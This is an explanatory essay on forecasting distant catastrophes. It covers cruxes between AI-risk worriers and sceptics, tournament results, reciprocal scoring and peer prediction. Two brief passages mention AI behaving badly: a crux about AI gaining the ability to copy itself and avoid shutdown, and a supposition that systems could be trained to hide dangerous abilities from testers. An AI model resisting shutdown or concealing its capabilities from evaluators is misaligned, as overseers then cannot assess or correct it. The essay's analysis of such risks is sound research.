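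The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. According to the eight superforecasters' answers, nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). The most informative of the 13, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, provided 6.3% of the information an oracle would, and the one about the takeover of administrative decisions provided 3.6%. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029 provided 0.3%.

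The comparison favoured the new questions, because most of them had already passed a screening that included the same eight superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the popular questions mainly by number of users. The screening also wasn't very reliable. The question about large-scale deaths failed it, but the researchers later added it back. One person can also noticeably change an average of eight. The question about administrative decisions scored high partly because one person found it very informative, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

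Still, asking experts what would change their minds plausibly produces more informative questions than choosing questions by their number of users. People often answer popular questions because they find the events interesting in themselves. In a wider sample of questions from the sites, only 7% of the topics concerned harm done by AI, compared with 20% in the interview set.

The researchers required the events in a tree to be informative about extinction, but not to cause or prevent it. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast extinction with and without four of the events. These forecasts will record how people think the events are linked to extinction, but the page stays open until 2100, and no one would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

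### Sceptics and worriers look for a crux

Intermediate questions could also help people who disagree about a distant risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. All of the worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, debated online and over video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

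At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If there were no such finding, the worried group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for years without developing those abilities. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point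 gap, or about 5%.

The arithmetic of probability largely explains why no crux did much better. A sceptic who expected a likely event to persuade him would already be less sceptical. If he gives catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and a crux a probability of 10%, the crux can't raise his forecast above 0.12%/10%, or 1.2%, even if he thinks catastrophe is impossible without it. An event that would raise his forecast to 20% can have a probability of at most 0.6%.

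The two sides also wanted different information. The worried group's best cruxes were about progress in making AI systems do what people want, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Much of the disagreement was about events after 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

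Discussing these results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggested that the worried group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has to. Another agreed that this was probably why, but replied that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That reply depends on skill at forecasting near-term questions carrying over to questions about the fate of humanity.

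### Does skill at near questions carry over?

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to critics, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournaments that identified superforecasters mostly asked about events with a 10–90% chance of happening, because those questions best distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. They expect the advantage from selecting and training forecasters to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, although nobody knows how quickly.

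The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let the Forecasting Research Institute compare the same people's near and distant forecasts. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered some or all of 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

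Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed a way to measure such explanations. If a participant gives an event a 40% chance, reads an explanation and moves to 60%, and the event then happens, her Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16. Whoever wrote the explanation gets credit for the 0.20 improvement, but loses 0.20 if the event doesn't happen. This rewards good arguments better than a vote on persuasiveness would, but only on questions that resolve.

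Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's mind much in four months. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. Short-range scores therefore have little chance of showing whether these participants are right, as with Nora and Omar, who agree about the warning sign.

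By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
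| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress, and there the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

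Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a group of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

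A forecaster can score well on questions that resolve soon by assuming that the future will resemble the past, but that assumption is little help in predicting an unprecedented catastrophe. This is a problem for a client who wants to use those scores to choose whom to trust.

### What the missing correlation shows

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks than the others. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

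Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure a person's skill well. If 38 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 60% still scores better than one who always says 70% nearly a quarter of the time. The tournament's questions also weren't independent, because faster progress in language models could make a forecaster wrong on several at once.

Luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If luck accounts for a share *k* of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation *r* between skill and risk estimates will appear as about *r*√(1 − *k*). With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21 if luck explained half the differences, which the tournament would probably have detected, but as 0.09 if luck explained 90%, which it would probably have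 missed. The participants were also a select group, and a narrow range of skill makes a correlation harder to find.

The result is therefore decent evidence against a very strong relationship but weak evidence against a moderate one. More questions will resolve in 2030, which should reduce the role of luck.

Even a perfect measure of short-run skill wouldn't show whether that skill carries over to long-run questions. A strong correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates would show only that people who are good at near questions tend to be more worried, or less worried, than other people, and they could still be wrong about 2100. The correlation could also be zero even if short-run skill made people much better at judging long-run risks, as long as less skilled people erred in both directions. For now, a client who listened only to the most accurate participants would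 get roughly the same estimates as one who listened to everybody.

The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, but this supports their fears about extinction only if benchmark results are linked to that risk. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had not found progress in many AI abilities to be a strong crux, so a sceptic could admit to a serious mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad without becoming much more worried. The mistake is a better reason to doubt the sceptic's dates for future AI abilities than to doubt his estimate of extinction risk.

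### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

The best direct evidence about long-range skill comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and changes to national borders. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. They spent about a minute on each country.

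Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for the other participants. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true average frequency, which nobody could have known at the time. Events they gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so the experts weren't just raising more alarms. But experts on borders and secession did no better than other people on their own subject, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

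Accuracy also declined more slowly on the nuclear questions, where going from a 5-year forecast to a 25-year one added about 0.04 to the average Brier score, compared with about 0.10 on the border questions. This suggests that when expertise helps with near forecasts in a field, it may also help with distant ones, but the border results show that a client can't assume this.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups on 126 combinations of country and period, but every positive answer came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear experts. The scale went up in steps of 10%, and participants had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of answers were zero. The study can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

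For slow-moving risks, a short-range forecast sometimes implies a long-range one. If a risk is constant and has a probability *f* in each period, its probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who sees a 20% chance over five years should give 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Scoring her on the first five years would then test all three forecasts at once. The participants' forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed from those this rule implies by eight percentage points on average, although some participants may have had good reasons to expect the risk to change.

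In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers:

| Period | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better for the first two periods because they gave lower probabilities and nobody used a nuclear weapon. The lower probability always scores better on a single event that doesn't happen, and if someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others. As in the tournament, the group with the better short-range record didn't have a distinctive view of the distant future. The two groups nearly agreed about the next 50 and 100 years, so preferring the experts hardly changes the forecast for 2097.

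### Paying people to change their minds

Tetlock and colleagues were frustrated that both believers and disbelievers in long-range forecasting could explain away almost any result. They propose that opposing schools make "reputational bets" by agreeing in advance how much a given result should change their minds, with scorecards to encourage both sides to honour the bets.

Before 2030, a client could write down that Nora will move to 25% if the warning sign appears and that Omar will stay at 10%. If the sign appears and Nora stays at 10% too, everyone can see that she has broken her word. This would prevent a common evasion, in which people decide that evidence is unimportant only after it has gone against them.

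But paying for kept promises rewards consistency, and Omar can earn the full reward by doing nothing. If the client pays more for larger updates, both forecasters have a reason to promise larger updates than they believe in. A rigid promise may also be wrong by the time the sign appears. If the sign appears in the same month as a treaty that makes the catastrophe much less likely, Nora should move to less than 25%, and fining her for that would punish her for using what she knows. The client could promise to judge such cases sensibly, but she would then be paying Nora for agreeing with the client's view of the evidence.

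### When improving the indicator makes things worse

Intermediate questions become more dangerous when people act on them. An action can improve an indicator that predicts an outcome well, yet still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it is a known risk when regulators approve drugs based on a surrogate measure such as a blood test.

Suppose a regulator oversees chemical plants, half of them well run and half badly run. Over ten years, a well-run plant has a 2% chance of a major accident and a badly run one has a 10% chance. Staff report many near misses at 80% of the badly run plants but at only 20% of the well-run ones. A plant with many reports therefore has an accident risk of 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%), compared with 3.6% for a plant with few, so the reports are a useful warning sign.

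The regulator now fines plants for every near miss. Staff stop reporting them, so managers no longer hear about faults, and the risk of an accident rises to 3% at well-run plants and 12% at badly run ones. Every plant now has few reports. Anyone relying on the old link between reports and risk would conclude that the average risk had fallen from 6% to 3.6%, when it has risen to 7.5%.

In this example, the number of reports did not affect safety directly. It predicted accidents because both depended on how well the plant was run. But the paradox can also arise when an indicator does affect the outcome. Suppose a new training course raises inspection scores at nine plants where the scores make no difference to safety, and lowers them at a tenth where safety depends heavily on them. The average score goes up, and so does the number of accidents.

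Scoring forecasters on the indicator doesn't protect against this. A forecaster who correctly predicts that the fines will reduce reports gets an excellent score, whether or not she foresees the accidents. A similar problem could affect the crux about dangerous AI abilities. If developers trained their systems to hide those abilities from testers, the question would be more likely to resolve as "no", which would wrongly reassure the worried participants.

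One precaution is to test the action itself. The regulator could introduce fines at randomly chosen plants, then count accidents as well as reports at plants with and without fines. This works for risks common enough to count, but if a major accident happens at 6% of plants in a decade, the test would need hundreds of plants and many years.

For rarer catastrophes, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters how likely the catastrophe is with a proposed policy and without it, assuming the policy takes effect at once. This avoids relying on the indicator, but no one can observe both outcomes, so they would score each team on how well it predicts another team's answers.

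## Reciprocal scoring

An organiser who can't score forecasts against the outcome can score them against other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to do this that produces a score within days, however distant or unobservable the outcome is:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, such as superforecasters.
2. She divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
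3. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
4. She works out each team's median forecast.
5. She pays each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between his forecast and the other team's median.

This encourages honesty only if a forecaster's best guess about the other team's median is also his best guess about the truth.

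Scoring by squared distance, like the Brier score, barely penalises differences between small probabilities. If the other team's median for human extinction is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses less than a cent of a $100 prize. The organiser could compare the logarithms of the forecasts instead.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see one another's plans. If all three give the same number, each wins a prize; otherwise nobody does.

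Forecasters who win a prize for matching each other's answers might all work hard and say 500 million. But if they all say 0, nobody gains by switching, because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. The organiser can't recognise this uninformative equilibrium, because she doesn't know what answer careful work would have produced.

Karger and colleagues solve this by including a forecaster, Anna, who always works hard. They assume that Bob and Charlie know someone like her is taking part, and that everyone who does the work arrives at the same number. Under these assumptions, an answer of 0 can never win. They conclude that all three will say 500 million, and that one forecaster like Anna would be enough even among a million.

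That conclusion is too strong. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, the three numbers won't match no matter what Bob does, so he has no reason to work either. If the prize is $100 and Bob values his effort at $20, he should work only if he thinks Charlie is more than 20% likely to. With 200 forecasters, he shouldn't work even if each of the others is 99% likely to, because there is only a 14% chance that all of them will.

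With scoring against a median, forecasters don't all have to match, but a single forecaster like Anna has even less influence. If she belongs to a team of twelve and the other eleven answer 0, the team's median is 0, and the opposing team scores best by answering 0 too. The method therefore works only if forecasters expect most of the other team to make an effort. Alexander similarly argues in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that good forecasters who expect low-quality answers from the rest will give low-quality answers themselves. He thinks superforecasters may avoid this because they all know that the others are good.

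To discourage laziness further, Karger and colleagues would require regular contributions to the team's discussions and have outside judges reward the best written reasoning.

### When a hard-working forecaster misreports

A forecaster who has researched a question carefully may still have reason to misreport her estimate. Suppose she believes the risk of some catastrophe is 2% but thinks the other team underrates new dangers and will say 0.5%. She can expect to score best by saying 0.5% too. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so betting that they are biased is a poor strategy. This is convincing for elections, but much less so for AI. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which gives a forecaster grounds to expect another underestimate.

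A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues imagine an important article in a language that few forecasters read. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use it in her forecast. With only 12 opponents, the chance that all of them miss it rises to 28%.

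The assumption that opponents' chances of finding the article are independent is also doubtful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the article is too obscure for any opponent to find, and that otherwise each opponent has a 20% chance of finding it. Each opponent's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that all 50 miss it is about 50%. An opponent who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

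Finally, a forecaster might have a friend on the other team. One friend can't shift his team's median much, but he can tell her what his team will forecast, which saves her the research. The proposed defences are anonymity, monitoring of the discussions, and more than two teams. Alexander doubts that these would stop a dedicated cheater, but notes that most tournaments survive despite being open to cheating in theory.

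### The effect of a shared starting point

Even without bias, secrets or cheating, forecasters who want to match one another may ignore much of what they learn. Karger and colleagues' formal model helps show when this happens.

Let θ be the true answer. A forecaster's research gives her a signal *s*, which is θ plus a random error, and more effort makes the error smaller. She cares about being right, so she loses α times the squared distance between her forecast *f* and θ. Because of the prize, she also loses π times the squared distance between *f* and the average forecast, *f̄*. Her best forecast is

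*f* = *w* E[θ | *s*] + (1 − *w*) E[*f̄* | *s*], where *w* = α/(α + π).

She averages her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what others will say, with weights that depend on how much each matters to her.

Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters consider every possible answer equally likely before doing any research (a flat prior). A forecaster's best estimate of the truth, θ, is then her signal, *s*. If the others report their signals, their errors cancel out and *f̄* equals θ, so her best estimate of *f̄* is also *s*. She therefore reports *s*, even if she cares only slightly about the truth.

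Real forecasters usually have some idea of the answer before they begin. Suppose they all start with a normal distribution for θ with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 might stand for last year's figure. Suppose the error in each signal also has variance 1. The starting point and the signal then deserve equal weight, so the honest report is *s*/2. If the others report a fraction *k* of their signals, the average forecast will be *k*θ, which she expects to be *ks*/2. Her best report is

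*f* = *w* × *s*/2 + (1 − *w*) × *ks*/2.

If everyone follows the same rule, *f* equals *ks*, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Weight on the truth (*w*) | Share of the signal reported (*k*) | Report for a signal of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, everybody has useful information but nobody reports any of it. Suppose a forecaster has a signal of 2 and cares only about matching the others' reports. She estimates the truth at 1, so she expects the others' signals to average 1. If they are honest, they will halve their signals, and she should report 0.5. But if they reason as she does, they will report a quarter of their signals, and she should report 0.25. Each further step halves her report again, until she reports the starting point.

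A larger prize makes the problem worse because it lowers *w*, and it can also discourage research. In this model, a forecaster gains (α + π*k*)²/(α + π) from reducing the variance of her estimate by one unit. If α is 1, that gain is 1 with no prize, 0.89 with π = 1, and 0.33 with π = 9. It falls because the other forecasts hardly depend on the truth, so knowing the truth hardly helps her match them. With a flat prior, *k* is 1 and the same prizes would raise the gain to 2 and 10. Karger and colleagues' advice to offer large prizes therefore depends on the flat prior.

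The distortion is smaller when research is very informative. If the error in the signal has a variance of 1/9, an honest forecaster reports 90% of the signal and one with *w* = 0.5 reports 82%. The distortion is larger for questions about human extinction, because research resolves little of the uncertainty and everyone can look up the same published estimates.

### An experiment with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were. One of the four was a value that they thought the outcome had only a 5% chance of falling below.

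The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, regardless of accuracy.

| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five numbers | Minutes spent |
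|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

These are medians, and lower is better. The researchers set the control group's average error to zero, and its median is below zero because some very bad forecasts raised the average.

By median, the reciprocal and Brier groups were practically equal (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The averages give weaker evidence that the reciprocal group beat the control group, since its lead was 0.12, less than two standard errors.

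The Brier group did better than the reciprocal group when all five numbers were scored together (*p* = 0.03), but this measure isn't a proper score. It adds up the squared distances between each number and the outcome, so a forecaster minimises her expected error by giving her average estimate five times, which hides her uncertainty. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Because the measure favours narrow ranges whether or not they are justified, the Brier group's lead is poor evidence that it judged uncertainty better.

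Lehmann raises a more serious objection, that the experiment didn't test reciprocal scoring as its inventors describe it. Two similar groups were supposed to predict each other, but in the experiment ordinary people predicted a panel of much better forecasters, whom the researchers were scoring on the outcomes. A participant who thinks the panel knows far more than she does has good reason to treat its forecast as the truth. A superforecaster has less reason to think her equals know far more than she does, and nobody can score the panel on the outcome of a question about 2100.

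The participants' instructions complicate this objection. Participants forecast well even though the instructions had led them to believe that the superforecasters on the panel would also be scored on matching other superforecasters. But the instructions also described superforecasters as very accurate and advised participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Many may have taken this advice and ignored the panel. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the panel's 75,000.

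The control group's instructions differed in more than the scoring. The researchers asked its members to answer as they would among friends, but told the other two groups that the aim was to find new superforecasters. That appeal may explain some of the improvement. The experiment is decent evidence that ordinary people will work for a reciprocal score when told that accuracy earns the best one, but it doesn't show how experts would behave if they had to predict their peers' forecasts without that advice.

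### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on a question that nobody could settle. They recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters and asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first without any sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies, two of which were packages of several measures. The forecasters had to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed. These assumptions avoid a problem with ordinary conditional forecasts, in which the adoption of a mask mandate, for example, is a sign that the epidemic is severe.

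The teams had two weeks. Members worked alone for four days, then shared their reasoning on a message board that the other team couldn't see. These are some of the combined estimates:

| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order | 48,000 |
| Stay-at-home order alone | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate alone | 20,750 |
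| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of this agreement required no knowledge of epidemics. A package that includes a stay-at-home order should save at least as many lives as the order alone, and banning gatherings of more than ten people should save at least as many as banning gatherings of more than fifty.

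In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Some also thought the other team was biased or lacked information they had. Karger and colleagues had hoped that strong track records would keep forecasters from suspecting the other team of bias, and that large teams whose members shared what they knew would leave little private information.

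The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But 15% of the expected death toll is about 42,000 deaths, nearly as many as the strongest package was supposed to prevent. The shading probably did less damage than that, because most respondents reported none, and an equal error in the forecasts with and without a policy would cancel out in the estimate of the policy's effect.

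### Agreement is not accuracy

Only the forecasts that assumed no policy change could be checked, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For all of 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The forecasters had typically given only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths.

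Many experts also underestimated the epidemic, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, but it gave nobody a reason to correct it. A forecaster who foresaw 379,000 deaths but expected the other team to predict 280,000 would have earned more by predicting 280,000.

A simple model shows how little the agreement between the teams reveals. Suppose a team's estimates vary across policies because of real differences between the policies (variance *T*), mistakes that both teams share (*S*) and mistakes of its own (*U*). If these are unrelated, the correlation between the teams is (*T* + *S*)/(*T* + *S* + *U*), while each team's correlation with the truth is the square root of *T*/(*T* + *S* + *U*). Treating 0.83 as an ordinary correlation gives these results:

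| Share of the agreement due to shared mistakes | Correlation between teams | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.83 | 0 |

Both teams are likely to make the same mistakes when they read the same epidemiological models and news reports. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They consider this a greater danger for forecasts about policies than for predictions that will eventually resolve. When teams disagree, the three researchers suggest another round in which each team predicts how the other reacted to its arguments. That may uncover why the teams disagreed, but it can't reveal a mistake both made from the start.

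Later research offers a partial check on the forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' study of 114 European regions, which found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. It also found that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

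The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Karger and colleagues point out that their hypothetical order was considerably stricter than many real American ones. Alexander, who compared the forecasts with a different paper, by Brauner and colleagues, suspects that those researchers measured what the orders added to other restrictions, while the forecasters counted the orders' total effect. Both explanations are plausible, but if different definitions can always explain a mismatch, a match isn't strong evidence either.

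Alexander also wouldn't have been very impressed by a perfect match, because anyone who looked into the subject could have decided that Brauner and colleagues' paper was the best available and reported its results as their forecast. That would be a sensible way to forecast, but the forecasts would add nothing to the paper, and comparing the two wouldn't be an independent test.

### Who predicted the others best?

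The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of catastrophes, used a different version of reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and their reciprocal score depended on the latter.

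Separating the two answers lets a participant state an unpopular belief without losing points. But she no longer earns points for working on that belief, except where the work also helps her predict other people.

Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, and in both groups the people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. This was true of every source of catastrophe in the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Hadshar compares the median forecasts for AI by 2100 with those of the fifth of each group that had the best reciprocal scores:

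| Outcome and group | Everyone | Best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI causes extinction, experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who understand others' opinions also understand the world better, these figures are a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. Hadshar considers the premise plausible and cites evidence that reciprocal scores are related to accuracy on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. The best fifth of the experts also consisted of only five people.

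A simpler explanation for the pattern is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with typical opinions predict the group well without any special insight. Suppose the median participant puts a risk at 1%, while one person puts it at 0.5% and another at 10%. If both assume the others agree with them, the first is wrong about the group by half a percentage point and the second by nine points. The first gets the better reciprocal score even if the true risk is 10%.

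Some of the tournament's results fit this explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That mistake would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI. Superforecasters were also no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

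The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, so the questions that have resolved so far don't support the low estimates either. This finding is compatible with a link between reciprocal scores and accuracy, because a score can be moderately related to two things that are unrelated to each other. But it means that only the reciprocal scores themselves give a reason to trust the best scorers' estimates of extinction risk.

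Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose testing the method by pairing each distant question with a reciprocal one, a practice they call shadowing. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, because forecasters who will be scored tomorrow should be more careful than those who must wait 20 years. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers could check whether the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts in 2022 were also better at predicting events.

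## Peer prediction and markets that resolve themselves

Reciprocal scoring needs a panel of forecasters good enough for their median to stand in for the truth. Economists and computer scientists have designed dozens of other rules that pay people by comparing their answers, many of which don't require anyone to have a track record. People who have examined the same thing tend to give related answers, so a suitable payment rule can make honesty each person's best strategy, as long as the others are honest too.

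### Paying for matching answers

The simplest rule is output agreement, which pays two people a fixed sum if their answers match and nothing if they don't. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game that got people to label images. Two players saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game paired players at random, so they had little chance to agree on answers beforehand.

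Lehmann illustrates the weakness of this rule with a picture of an Iberian lynx. If a player recognises the species but doubts that her partner will, she does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

Paying for agreement can also suppress warnings. Suppose one in ten designs for a chemical plant is unsafe, and a reviewer who studies a design reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. If she concludes that a design is unsafe, the chance that it really is unsafe is only 31%, because unsafe designs are rare. The chance that a second reviewer will also call it unsafe is

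0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

She has a 62% chance of matching him if she says "safe", so she keeps her warning to herself.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that agreement is a better basis for payment when people rank things. Their rule rewards two people for each pair of items they put in the same order. Honest ranking is the best strategy if each person thinks a peer is more likely to share her view of any pair than to reverse it. A client could use the rule by asking experts to rank ten risks rather than give probabilities.

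However, the proof assumes that the items are interchangeable until people look at the evidence. If everybody starts by believing that pandemics are more dangerous than asteroids, an expert who finds evidence to the contrary is in the same position as the player who recognises the lynx. So far the rule has been tested only on simulated rankings and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, so the results can't show how people would behave if their pay depended on the rule.

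### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. The organiser uses each person's answer to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen peer will give a particular answer. She then scores that probability against the peer's actual answer, using a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a risk is equally likely to be high or low, and each forecaster's research gives the right answer 80% of the time. A forecaster whose research points to "high" is 80% sure that the risk is high. The chance that a peer's research also points to "high" is

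0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The organiser therefore treats the answer "high" as a 68% forecast that the peer will say "high", and the answer "low" as a 32% forecast. If the peer is honest, the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.218 when she tells the truth (0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68²) and 0.347 when she lies (0.68 × 0.68² + 0.32 × 0.32²).

Peer prediction also gives the plant reviewer a reason to report her warning. The organiser treats a report of "unsafe" as a forecast that the second reviewer has a 38% chance of saying "unsafe", and a report of "safe" as a forecast of 22%. The first reviewer believes the chance is 38%, so she expects a loss of 0.237 if she reports honestly and 0.265 if she hides the warning.

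The organiser can do this only if she knows how common unsafe designs are and how reliable the reviewers are. If she wrongly assumes that half of all designs are unsafe, she will treat the two answers as forecasts of 68% and 32%. The reviewer's true belief of 38% is closer to 32%, so the reviewer will say "safe". Nobody knows how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, and that is usually what the client wants to find out.

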